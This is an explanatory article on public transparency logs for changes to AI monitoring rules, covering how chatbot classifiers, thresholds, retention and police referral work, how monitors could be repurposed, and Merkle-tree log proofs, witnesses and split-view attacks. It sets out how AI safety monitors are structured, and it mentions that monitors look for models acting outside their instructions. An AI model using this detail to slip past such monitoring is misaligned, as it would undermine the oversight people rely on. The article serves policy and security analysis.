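# Public transparency logs for changes to AI monitoring rules and classifiers

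## What AI monitors flag, keep and disclose, and who can change it

An AI monitor is a system that examines the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI service and flags some of them. Companies that offer language models over the internet run several monitors at once, mostly to catch people seeking help with weapons, fraud, hacking or violence, and increasingly to catch models that act outside their instructions. A flag can lead the company to block an answer, close an account, keep a record longer or contact the police. Monitoring rules are the classifiers, thresholds, match lists, written policies, retention periods and disclosure rules that determine what a monitor flags, how long the company keeps the records and who may see them.

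A company can change most of these rules in private and at short notice. One possible safeguard is a transparency log. This is a public, append-only record whose operator can prove that no existing entry was changed or removed. Such logs already exist for web certificates, for the encryption keys of messaging apps and for software releases. No AI developer appears to run one for its monitoring rules, so much of the evidence on whether the idea would work comes from those other systems.

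### One conversation, stage by stage

Suppose a man who has lost his job uploads a photograph of his old workplace to a chatbot, asks when the building closes, and an hour later asks about rifles. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each described enough of their monitoring for us to trace how a composite of the two systems would handle his conversation.

The photograph is checked against a match list, which holds fingerprints of known items. According to Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* (2026), the company computes a perceptual hash of each image sent to its own services, a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Anthropic compares the hash with a database of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.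 If there is a match, Anthropic sends the center information about the input and the account, and notifies the user. A picture of an office would not match. If the man had reached Claude through Google's cloud, both companies would have set rules for the conversation, because Google also applies its own image classifier, separate from Anthropic's filters, according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

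His words go to classifiers, models trained to sort harmful text from harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's design for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A first classifier that uses little compute screens everything, and whatever it flags goes to a slower, more accurate second one. A first-stage flag only escalates the exchange and does not refuse it, so the team could accept many false alarms there. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

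A classifier produces a score, and a threshold determines which scores are flagged. For that version, Cunningham and colleagues set the second-stage threshold so that the classifier, on its own, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a trial alongside the live service, their finished system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 exchanges per million. Anthropic had reported a rate of 0.38%, or 3,800 per million, for an earlier generation. The drop reflects a new design as well as new thresholds.

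A classifier's score can lead to responses other than allowing or blocking a request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open-weight classifier that returns a verdict, a policy category and a confidence score. The application's operator decides how to respond to each combination. For example, the operator might block a request flagged for cyber abuse with high confidence, but send one flagged for regulated advice with low confidence to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

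For harder judgments, OpenAI has a language model read a written policy. In fields such as biology and self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and a model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it. Because the model receives the policy along with the content and doesn't have to learn it in training, OpenAI can change what it flags by editing a document, which is faster than retraining a classifier. OpenAI often launches a new model under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more. It says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled samples can still do better than this method and costs less to run, so both remain in use.

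The man's questions are ordinary individually but less so together, and both companies look for patterns that single messages do not show. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one method, which the company uses for computer-use tools and possible cyber abuse, in which software summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for concerns about the account. Once a classifier fires, Anthropic has several responses short of closing the account. It can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's message. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether.

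Trained reviewers at OpenAI then read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, according to the company's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They can dismiss the flag, ban the account (the user may appeal) or escalate the case. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. It calls its referral criteria "flexible" because a user planning violence may never state the target, means and timing. Earlier, in August 2025, Al-Sibai quoted OpenAI in Futurism as saying it "may refer" an imminent threat of serious physical harm. In the example, whether an officer visits the man depends on how a reviewer applies the flexible standard to two questions and a photograph.

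Police can also request user data from OpenAI. Under the policy that took effect in January (OpenAI, 2026), American authorities need a subpoena, court order or warrant for account data, and a warrant or its equivalent for the content of chats. The exception is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI will also preserve existing records for 90 days if it receives a valid request, and for another 90 if the authorities ask again. It notifies users before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids that or the circumstances are exceptional.

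The data police can obtain depends on what the company has kept. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs for businesses that build on its models for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect against harm. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the logs, but OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw particular models from this arrangement for particular customers after written notice.

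How long Anthropic keeps a chat depends on whether it has been flagged. When a consumer deletes a chat, the company removes it from back-end storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If an automated system has flagged the chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The same periods apply to flagged chats in Claude for Work and similar business products. Lowering the threshold for a flag therefore means that Anthropic can keep more people's chats for up to two years, even if the retention rule stays the same.

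### Settings that change without touching the main model

None of the rules in this pipeline sits inside the model that answers the user.

| Monitoring rule | What it decides | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Which content scores as harmful | Two-stage design of Cunningham and colleagues |
| Threshold | How high a score must be to raise a flag | Target of 0.1% of WildChat conversations |
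| Match list | Which known items trigger a report | Image database that Anthropic checks |
| Written policy | How a language model judges content | Policies for Safety Reasoner at OpenAI |
| Review rule | Which flags a person reads | Category and confidence routing in *HaloGuard 1.0* |
| Retention period | How long records last | 30 days, two years or seven years |
| Disclosure rule | Who outside the company learns of a flag | Police referral criteria at OpenAI |

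*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) places classifiers in the "system layer" of a deployed service, together with system prompts, retrieval, tool access and request routing. It notes that current governance frameworks mostly address the layer below, the model's weights. Under the paper's definition, an undisclosed change to a safety classifier is a silent update even if the weights stay the same, provided the change materially affects what users experience. The definition may therefore exclude a longer retention period or a new recipient for flags, since neither necessarily changes the chatbot's replies. Outsiders can sometimes detect a changed classifier by sending test prompts, but they can't detect a longer retention period that way.

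### Who can ask for a change

Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the company's usage policy and builds and runs the systems that enforce it. Its members come from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. According to Anthropic, the team also has outside specialists in terrorism, radicalization, child safety and mental health test its policies, and uses their findings in its detection systems. OpenAI also revises its detection methods and escalation criteria after advice from inside and outside the company.

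Governments can also influence monitoring rules more directly than by giving advice. The US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year testing Claude and drew up a list of indicators of worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the list to train and test a classifier. In tests it caught 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms, but the prompts were synthetic, and the result is weak evidence of how often it would flag a physics student. The agency had in effect written part of a monitoring rule. Few people would object to this one, but governments could use the same channel to make other requests.

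Legislatures can override a company's promises. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child abuse images, so the company keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Officials may also ask OpenAI to remove or restrict particular content. OpenAI asks for such requests in writing, from an official address and with a legal basis, and commits to considering their effect on human rights.

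Large customers have influence too. Anthropic worked with more than 100 of them, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemic, on the redesign announced in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026). Ordinary users had no comparable role. Outside evaluators have recently gained access, though being able to evaluate a system is much less than having a right to approve changes to it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as independent assessors of the company's safeguards and monitoring systems.

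### Three routes to repurposing

Repurposing means using a monitor built for one stated purpose for another, such as censorship or political surveillance. It takes little new machinery.

The most obvious way to repurpose a monitor is to widen the definition of what it flags. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, the open version of its policy-reading model, to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. It suggests uses such as finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum or fake reviews on a review site, but a developer could also supply a policy describing criticism of a head of state. If the monitor uses a match list, the operator only has to add fingerprints, and the software compares them in the same way whether the original picture showed a crime or a protest banner. Lowering a threshold also makes the monitor flag more, without adding a new category.

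A longer retention period doesn't change what a monitor flags today, but it increases what someone can search later. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with its model Fable 5 because serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and a monitor can't connect exchanges if it discards each one immediately. This is a sound reason, but the stored conversations would be just as useful for a later purpose, and a warrant can obtain them only if they still exist.

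Sending flags to a new recipient changes a monitor's purpose, even if it flags the same things. Anthropic customers who adopt the September redesign can hold the monitored data in their own cloud storage, and they receive the flags directly, with no review by Anthropic staff. OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, gives the customer full alerts and shows OpenAI only their category and severity. Both designs keep content away from the developer's employees, which improves privacy for a customer such as a bank or hospital. The effect on the customer's own employees is mixed, because their employer's security team now receives flags from a frontier developer's classifiers. Many employers could already read this traffic, but most lacked such a capable tool for sorting it.

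Technical limits on access do not determine who controls the rules, because someone can still replace a classifier that no employee can observe at work. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues that encryption and remote attestation (a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running) give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone, but he lists software updates among the open problems.

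### Hashes, signatures, commitments and the log

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file produces an entirely different string, and nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. The perceptual hash in a match list, by contrast, should barely change when the picture changes slightly.

A signer uses a private key to create a digital signature for a file. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed that exact file, but the signature does not show that the file's contents are true.

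A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden content, so its author can reveal the content later but cannot alter it. In a common construction, the author publishes the hash *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where *m* is the content and *r* is a long random string. To open the commitment, the author releases *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c*. The random string matters most when the content is easy to guess. A threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimals has only 101 possible values, and without *r* an attacker could hash them all and see which one matches *c*.

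A transparency log combines these tools. The log operator appends each new entry and signs a statement of the log's current state. A tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree, lets others check that the new state still contains everything in the old one. A log watcher reads new entries and looks for wrong ones. (Engineers who work on web certificates call this party a "monitor", which is unrelated to an AI monitor.) A witness is an independent party that checks that the log's current state extends the last state the witness saw, then countersigns it. This makes it harder for the operator to show a regulator one history and a journalist another. A log for monitoring rules would receive an entry, or a commitment to one, whenever the company changed a classifier, a policy, a retention period or a recipient.

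Whether such a log would restrain anyone depends on what it can detect, who checks it, and what it cannot prevent. It can prove that old entries stayed in place, but not that the company entered every change or that the classifier in the log is the one in use. People must read the entries to find problems, and judging a new classifier is harder than spotting a web certificate issued to the wrong party. The log also would not stop a company from accurately recording a bad rule and applying it the same day.

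## What an append-only log can prove

If a company listed its rule changes in an ordinary database, an administrator could later edit a row and leave no trace. In 1991 the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked on a similar problem, the backdating of digital documents. In their scheme, a time-stamping service puts a hash of the previous record into each new one, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the links after it. Checking such a chain is slow because a reader has to recompute all the later links to confirm that an old record still belongs to it. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach replaced the chain with a tree of hashes in 2009. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports that their proofs took up only 3 KB for a log of 80 million events.

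Modern transparency logs use almost the same tree. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), also known as RFC 6962, specified it for web certificates, and later designs still use its formulas.

### Eight entries in a tree

Suppose a company has logged eight changes to its monitoring rules, d0 to d7, and d5 lowers the threshold of a weapons classifier. The log operator hashes each entry to get a leaf (L0 to L7), hashes the leaves in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value remains, the root R.

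```
                     R
               /           \
       N0123                   N4567
      /     \                 /     \
  N01         N23         N45         N67
 /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
L0    L1    L2    L3    L4    L5    L6    L7
```

RFC 6962 uses one formula for leaves and another for the nodes above them:

- L5 = H(0x00 || d5)
- N45 = H(0x01 || L4 || L5)

Here H is SHA-256, a hash function with a 32-byte output, and || joins two strings end to end. The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from nodes. Without them, the 64-byte string L4 || L5 would hash to N45 whether a reader treated it as a pair of hashes or as an entry, so the operator could falsely claim to have logged that string as an entry.

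The tree can hold any number of entries. The left branch takes the largest power of two that is smaller than the total, so a tree of seven entries has four on the left and three on the right. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint.

### Checking one entry

A customer who holds the checkpoint for all eight entries wants to confirm that the log contains d5. Downloading the other seven would work, but the operator can instead send an inclusion proof, a short list of the hashes that the customer can't compute from d5. In this tree there are three: L4, N67 and N0123. The customer then works upward:

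1. Hash the entry to get L5 = H(0x00 || d5).
2. Combine it with L4 to get N45 = H(0x01 || L4 || L5).
3. Combine that with N67 to get N4567 = H(0x01 || N45 || N67).
4. Combine that with N0123 to get H(0x01 || N0123 || N4567), and compare the result with R.

The entry's position determines which hash goes on the left at each step. If the result equals R, d5 is in the tree. To make a different entry produce the same root, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

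Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by only one hash. For a log of 1,048,576 entries (2^20), the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. An AI company that logged ten rule changes a day would take about 287 years to reach that size, so a log watcher could download the whole log and rebuild the root. Short proofs would matter more to customer software that had to check, before sending each prompt, that the log contained the policy in force.

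### Checking that old entries survived

Suppose a journalist saved the company's checkpoint when the log had four entries and its root was N0123. When the log reaches eight entries, the journalist asks for a consistency proof from size four to size eight, and the operator sends a single hash, N4567. The journalist computes H(0x01 || N0123 || N4567) and compares the result with the new root, R. If they match, the new tree contains the old one unchanged as its left half. If the operator had changed d2 after the journalist saved the checkpoint, the left half would have a different hash, and the journalist's result would not match R.

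The proof is this short because four is a power of two. If the journalist had saved the checkpoint at size three, the operator would send L2, L3, N01 and N4567. The journalist would rebuild the old root from N01 and L2, then compute R with the other two hashes. A consistency proof for a log of *n* entries contains at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, plus one.

These checks take very little computation. In *Think Global, Act Local*, Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) timed them on a workstation, using a log of about 67 million entries that had grown by 30 entries since the last check. Verifying the consistency proof took about 6 microseconds, compared with 184 for verifying a signature.

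### What follows from a valid proof

If SHA-256 remains secure, a valid inclusion proof shows that a given entry is at a given position in the list that the root covers. A valid consistency proof shows that the newer list begins with all the entries of the older one, in the same order. The signatures prevent the operator from denying that it issued either checkpoint.

An append-only log also protects an honest operator from false accusations. *Transparency Overlays and Applications* (Chase and Meiklejohn, 2016) began the formal study of what these logs guarantee. One guarantee is that nobody can frame an operator that has behaved correctly, because an accuser would need conflicting statements signed by the operator.

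The protection begins only when someone outside the company saves a checkpoint. If the company rewrites its first hundred entries before then, the new tree will pass every check.

Valid proofs also don't show that the entries are true. A log entry may set retention at 30 days while the company's servers keep records for 90. If the entry is only a hash or a commitment, readers can't judge its content until the company releases the original. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda describes a directory of encryption keys that stores hashes in the log and the keys in a separate database. He warns that the operator must save each key before logging its hash, because log watchers can't distinguish a lost key from one the operator is hiding.

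A log's proofs still verify if an engineer lowers a threshold and nobody records the change. In *SoK*, a survey of log-based transparency, Hicks (2023) identifies this as the threat that remains once the cryptography is sound, because whoever is responsible for logging can interfere with what reaches the log. Browsers create pressure to log certificates because they can refuse any certificate that lacks a log's signed promise to include it, but monitoring rules have no equivalent check.

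Someone also has to read the entries. For certificates, Laurie and colleagues leave that job to domain owners and other interested parties. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often verify that the operator is behaving correctly but forget to check whether the entries are evidence of wrongdoing. Publishing more can also weaken accountability if it displaces other forms of scrutiny. Hicks cites research on English local authorities, where this happened after a duty to publish datasets replaced formal audits.

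### Two trees, each with valid proofs

The proofs so far concern one tree, but a dishonest operator can keep two. Suppose the company wants its customers' software to accept a classifier that flags political speech without outside researchers finding out. It builds two trees with the same first five entries, but d5 lowers the weapons threshold in the researchers' tree and adds the political classifier in the customers' tree. Each group receives signed checkpoints, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs that all verify.

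In a split view, the company shows two groups different versions of the log's tree. Once the trees differ, the company can't produce a consistency proof from one to the other, so it has to keep the groups on separate trees for as long as the log runs. The groups can therefore detect the attack by comparing what they have seen.

Laurie and colleagues proposed that everyone who uses the log share the latest checkpoints they have received, a practice called gossip. Two signed checkpoints with the same size but different roots prove that the operator misbehaved, and anyone can verify this. If the sizes differ, users ask the operator for a consistency proof. A refusal is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than two contradictory signatures.

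Laurie and colleagues left the mechanism for gossip to a later document. After seven years, Meiklejohn and colleagues quoted an assessment that gossip still had "next to no deployment in the wild". They attribute this to the existing proposals, which required major changes to internet infrastructure, communication among many parties, or blockchains.

### Witnesses

Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed having a small group of witnesses make the comparison. Their design requires little of each witness, and it can prevent a split view before a user accepts a checkpoint, whereas gossip exposes one afterwards.

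Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification for witnesses that serve many logs, the log operator sends a witness its new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that the witness cosigned, and a consistency proof between the two. The witness checks the operator's signature, confirms that the old size matches its own record, and verifies the proof. If all three checks pass, it saves the new checkpoint and returns a timestamped cosignature. The witness must check and save in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could leave it with the older checkpoint on record, and it might later cosign a tree that contradicts the newer one.

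A witness doesn't read the entries and needs to store only one checkpoint per log, so an organization can serve many logs with few resources. According to the *tlog cosignature* specification, a witness that cosigns a checkpoint asserts only that, at the stated time, the largest consistent tree it had seen for that log had the checkpoint's root. The operator may add extra lines to a checkpoint, but the witness makes no claim about them. If an AI company put its current policy version in those lines, the cosignatures would not confirm that it was correct.

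The timestamps help to date an entry. If a witness cosigned a checkpoint with five entries on Monday and one with six on Tuesday, the company can't later claim that the sixth entry was in the log the previous week.

One witness's cosignature shows only that the log's operator has not presented a split view to that witness, as a participant explained in 2022 on the developers' mailing list for Sigsum, a log for digital signatures. Users therefore need cosignatures from several independent witnesses.

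### How many witnesses must be dishonest

Suppose there are *n* witnesses and every user requires cosignatures from at least *k* of them. To maintain a split view, the operator needs *k* cosignatures on each of two conflicting checkpoints, or 2*k* in total. With only *n* witnesses, at least 2*k* − *n* of them must have signed both. An honest witness never signs two conflicting checkpoints, so each witness that signed both is dishonest or has lost control of its signing key.

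If a log has nine witnesses and a tree needs signatures from six, any two conflicting trees that both reach the threshold must share at least 2 × 6 − 9 = 3 signers. The operator therefore needs at least three dishonest witnesses to get both trees signed. Three are enough, because the operator can show one tree to three honest witnesses and the other tree to the remaining three, while the dishonest ones sign both.

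A higher threshold makes a split view harder to create, but it also takes fewer absent witnesses to stop the log. If users require cosignatures from at least *k* of *n* witnesses, the log can't advance once *n* − *k* + 1 witnesses are offline or refuse to sign.

| Cosignatures required, out of 9 | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Absent witnesses that stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
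| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

With a threshold of four out of nine witnesses, the operator can get two different trees signed even if every witness is honest, because two separate groups of four can each sign one.

Meiklejohn and colleagues use a rule familiar from other distributed systems: tolerating *F* dishonest witnesses takes 3*F* + 1 witnesses in total and 2*F* + 1 cosignatures. With ten witnesses, up to three of them dishonest, the threshold is seven. Any two groups of seven share at least four witnesses, so at least one shared witness is honest. But the three dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign, and then all seven honest ones must be online every time. The researchers considered perfect uptime unrealistic, and their simulations assumed a smaller share of dishonest witnesses. In the setting they modeled on certificate logs, with 12.5% of witnesses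 dishonest and the honest ones online 99% of the time, a new checkpoint reached enough witnesses in about half a second. The simulations ran on a single machine with an artificial network delay. They show that the protocol is fast, but they don't test whether suitable organizations would volunteer as witnesses.

Only independent witnesses should count in this arithmetic. Valsorda's key directory requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses: Mullvad, Geomys and Google's TrustFabric team. Any two pairs of witnesses share at least one member, but that member could be Geomys, Valsorda's own organization, which also runs the directory. If Geomys turned dishonest, it could show one tree to TrustFabric and another to Mullvad, and sign both as a witness. This hardly matters in a demonstration of the technology. For an AI company's log, it would be prudent to assume that any witness the company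 runs or pays for will sign whatever the company wants, and to set the threshold accordingly.

Users and log watchers also have to rely on the same group of witnesses. As another participant on the Sigsum mailing list pointed out, if users trust one set and log watchers trust a separate set, the operator can show each set a different tree and nobody will notice. The two sides may use different thresholds, but these must add up to more than the total number of witnesses. In Valsorda's example, software accepts any three cosignatures out of ten. Log watchers then need at least eight, so that at least one witness (3 + 8 − 10) has signed for both sides.

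### Holding log watchers in the past

An operator can also deceive log watchers without building a second tree. Sigsum's design notes *2021 08 31 checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describe an operator that keeps giving log watchers an old checkpoint, or moves them forward very slowly, while users receive new ones. A company could add its political classifier as entry 500 and have customers' software accept it while outside researchers still saw a log of 499 entries. Both groups would hold valid cosignatures on the same tree, and according to the notes, nobody could later prove that the operator or any witness had misbehaved.

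The remedy is to check the time on the cosignatures. Valsorda's log requests new cosignatures at least once a day even if nobody has added an entry, so a log watcher whose latest checkpoint is a week old can tell that something is wrong. He left this check out of his original code and later added it in 15 lines. The witness specification says that log watchers may need more cosignatures than ordinary users and that the operator must not be able to serve them a stale view, but it does not yet specify how they would get the extra cosignatures.

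### Finding the rule in force today

An inclusion proof can show that the log contains an entry telling the company to keep flagged chats for two years, but a later entry may have changed the period to seven. A user who wants to know the current period has to read every entry added since.

A verifiable map is a Merkle tree for looking up the current value of a name. It arranges its leaves by name, whereas a log arranges them by time. In the version that Meiklejohn and colleagues describe, the tree has 2²⁵⁶ leaves, one for every possible SHA-256 hash. The operator hashes a name, such as "retention of flagged chats", to find the leaf that holds its value. No computer could store the whole tree, and the operator doesn't need to, because nearly all the leaves hold the same default value. The operator can compute the hash of an empty branch once for each height and reuse it. A proof of a name's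 value has to contain only the hashes that differ from these defaults, so its size grows with the logarithm of the number of names in use.

Because each name has exactly one leaf, a map can also prove that a name has no value. This would be of limited use for monitoring rules, because a company could prove that it has no rule called "political speech" while monitoring the same speech under a rule called "civic integrity".

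A map alone provides weak evidence of its history, because the operator overwrites values in place and a reader can't efficiently check that nothing has disappeared between two roots. The company could extend retention from two years to seven on Tuesday and reverse the change on Wednesday, and anyone who checked only on Monday and Thursday would see no change. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a deliberate form of this, the oscillation attack, in which a server alternates between versions of the map. Someone who looks up a name then receives a value that is missing from the history shown to people who audit that name.

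For this reason, designers often combine the two structures. In a log-backed map, the operator adds every new map root to a log, so readers can check that everyone has been shown the same sequence of maps. Hicks notes that users still have to check collectively that the log and the map track the same names and values. In Mog, which Meiklejohn and colleagues built, each name in the map leads to a small log of all its past values, and a user can audit one name without auditing the whole structure.

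A company with a few hundred rules could start with a plain log, since anyone watching the log could replay it to work out the current rules. A map would be worth adding if customers' software had to check a rule without downloading the log. Valsorda describes Verifiable Indexes, an add-on for existing logs that would answer such queries. Its developers expect it to be ready for production by the end of 2026.

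### Private audit trails

A company can use a Merkle tree without publishing anything. Zhang's system, PunkGo, uses one this way to record what AI agents do on a person's own computer, and is designed to stop an agent from altering the record of its own actions. It uses the RFC 6962 formulas, and an inclusion proof in a log of 10,000 actions takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

The computer's owner, or anyone else with full administrative access, can stop the program, edit the stored records and build a new tree, and every proof from that tree will verify. Zhang excludes this attack from the system's guarantees and leaves the defenses (trusted hardware and outside copies of the root) to future work. This is reasonable when the record is meant to protect the owner from an agent. But an AI company that keeps a private record of its own rule changes would be both the administrator and the party whose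 conduct is in question, so the record would be weak evidence in its favor.

A company could also keep the entries private and send only its checkpoints to outside witnesses. An individual draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the main standards body for the internet, describes such a log but has no standing as a standard. If a court later ordered the company to produce its records, experts could rebuild the tree and compare its root with the one the witnesses had cosigned. A missing or altered entry would give a different root. Until then, nobody outside the company could read the entries. With a public log, a researcher could find the entry for a new political classifier the day after the company added it, without a court order or prior suspicion.

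## How a change to a monitoring rule would be logged

No AI developer appears to have published a format for logging changes to its monitoring rules, and no standard defines one. The design below is a sketch and has not been deployed. It combines fields from financial regulation, software logs and recent proposals for AI record-keeping.

An entry is useful only if someone can catch a false one, so transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* has designers identify the claims in a system, who makes them, who acts on them and who can check them. A domain owner can spot a false certificate for their domain, but monitoring rules have no equivalent checker. Checking a rule may require access to the company's servers, so an entry should include as much information as possible that outsiders can test.

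### The fields of an entry

Each entry needs a rule identifier, a name such as "weapons-text/threshold" that stays the same across versions. Readers can then find the whole history of a rule. The company could still retire a rule and start a harsher one under a new name, so log watchers would have to closely read the first entry under any new name.

The entry also gives a hash of the rule's old version and a hash of the new one. Google TrustFabric's *Claimant model tutorial* describes a simpler log, for phone updates, in which each entry holds one hash, a version number and a signature. Adding the old version's hash links a rule's entries into a chain. If one entry gives the new version as B and the rule's next entry gives the old version as C, the company changed the rule in between without logging it. Hashing what runs in production is practical, as Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate,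 which hosts AI models, already identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents. But none of the nine model providers they examined tied its content policy to a particular version of a model.

Each log entry would state the type of change: whether it affects what the monitor flags, how long the company retains records or to whom it discloses them. Some changes have mixed effects, such as shortening retention for businesses while lengthening it for consumers. *Silent Revision* (2026), which measures undisclosed changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, counts a commitment as weakened if it becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another. A log could likewise label a mixed change by its most intrusive effect.

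The plain-language description tells readers what the change does, but it is the easiest field to make misleading, because a company can accurately describe a minor edit and leave out a major one. *Silent Revision* defines the "silent revision rate" as the share of material changes missing from a developer's own account. The strict version of this rate counts partly announced changes as silent. Anyone with the old and new versions of a monitoring rule could apply the same test to the log's descriptions.

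The scope field lists the products, regions and customers affected. Regional differences matter because a government may ask for a filter only in its own country. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers whether developers disclose how their policies on acceptable use or model behavior vary by region. The field should also include trials on part of the traffic. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose that companies record pilots, staged releases and approvals limited to certain user groups. If a customer's identity is confidential, the entry could say "one government customer" and include a cryptographic commitment to the name.

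The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is a legal precedent for recording the approver. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to record when someone made a material change to the software, who made it, who approved it and what kind of change it was. A person chosen by senior management must also review any material change to the live trading environment beforehand. These provisions don't require firms to publish the records. A public log could give the approver's job title and a cryptographic commitment to the name instead of the name itself, since an employee who approves an unpopular rule might face harassment. Ojewale and colleagues would also record the approver's reasons and link to documents such as risk assessments.

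The effective time is when the rule starts to apply, which may differ from when the log accepts the entry. For a retention rule, the entry should also specify whether the new period covers records the company already holds. If the company withholds part of the rule, it adds a commitment to that part and a date for opening it. The entry should also give the rule's measured effect, because a description alone can't show how many people a change affects.

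### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot service handles 10 million conversations a day. Its weapons monitor flags 0.05% of them, or 5,000, and the company keeps each flagged conversation for 30 days. On March 1, the company lowers the monitor's threshold, which raises the share flagged to 0.4%, or 40,000 a day, and extends retention to two years. The company would make two entries in the log.

| Field | Entry 311 | Entry 312 |
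|---|---|---|
| Rule identifier | weapons-text/threshold | flagged-chats/retention |
| Old and new hashes | 7c1e…, e52d… | 90ab…, 4f07… |
| Type of change | Flag | Retain |
| Description | Lowers the score at which the weapons classifier flags a conversation | Keeps flagged conversations for two years, up from 30 days |
| Scope | Consumer chat, all regions | Consumer chat, all regions, new flags only |
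| Approver | Head of safeguards | Chief privacy officer |
| Effective time | March 1, 09:00 UTC | March 1, 09:00 UTC |
| Measured effect | Flags rise from 5,000 to 40,000 a day | No change in flags |
| Withheld part | Commitment to both threshold values, to be opened May 30 | None |

If the company logged only the file hashes, the public would learn that two files had changed on March 1 but couldn't tell whether the change was an eightfold increase in surveillance or a corrected typo. The hashes would be useful mainly as evidence if a court later ordered the company to produce the files.

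Descriptions would show the direction of both changes, but not whether the lower threshold adds 50 flags a day or 50,000. If the log also gave the measured flag rate, anyone could calculate how many flagged conversations the company holds. Before March, it flagged 5,000 conversations a day and kept each for 30 days, so it held 150,000 at a time. Under the new rules, it flags 40,000 a day and keeps each for 730 days, so it will eventually hold 29.2 million, about 195 times as many.

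Neither change would have this effect alone. With the lower threshold and the old retention period, the company would eventually hold 1.2 million conversations. With the old threshold and the longer retention period, it would hold 3.65 million. Log watchers therefore have to read entries together. They also can't rely on the number of stored conversations to spot the problem early, because it grows slowly. After 90 days, the company would hold only 3.6 million of the eventual 29.2 million.

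To estimate the new flag rate before March 1, the company could run the new threshold silently alongside the old one, as Anthropic did when it tested its two-stage classifier. A later entry should give the rate observed after the change. Readers could not tell from the rate whether the extra 35,000 conversations flagged each day concerned weapons or chemistry homework, and unless outsiders can test the classifier, they have to trust the company's measurement.

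### What the SCITT standard offers

A company would not have to invent the machinery for submitting these entries. In June 2026 the IETF published RFC 9943, which defines an architecture called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it with software suppliers in mind, but the log can hold any signed statement, and they list policy definitions among the examples. For a change to a monitoring rule, it would work as follows:

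1. The company writes the entry and signs it, along with its own identifier and the rule's. If the rule is secret or very large, the company can sign a hash in place of the full text.
2. The log operator checks the signature and applies a registration policy, which sets the conditions an entry must meet. The policy could reject an entry with no approver or description.
3. The operator adds the entry to the log and returns a receipt, a signed proof of inclusion that anyone with the operator's public key can check offline.

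SCITT also contains a close precedent for logging monitoring rules. The log operator must enter its own registration policy in the log and always apply the version it entered most recently. The operator may change the policy at any time, but it has to give auditors enough information to repeat the checks it made under each version. An AI company could accept the same obligation for its monitoring rules. Compliance would be harder to check, because an auditor would need the classifier and users' conversations to rerun the classifier, while a signature is easy to verify again.

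Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that SCITT, like other logs, can't stop an issuer from registering false statements or holding some back. An entry's position in the log also doesn't prove when the issuer signed it, so an entry for a monitoring rule needs to state when the rule takes effect.

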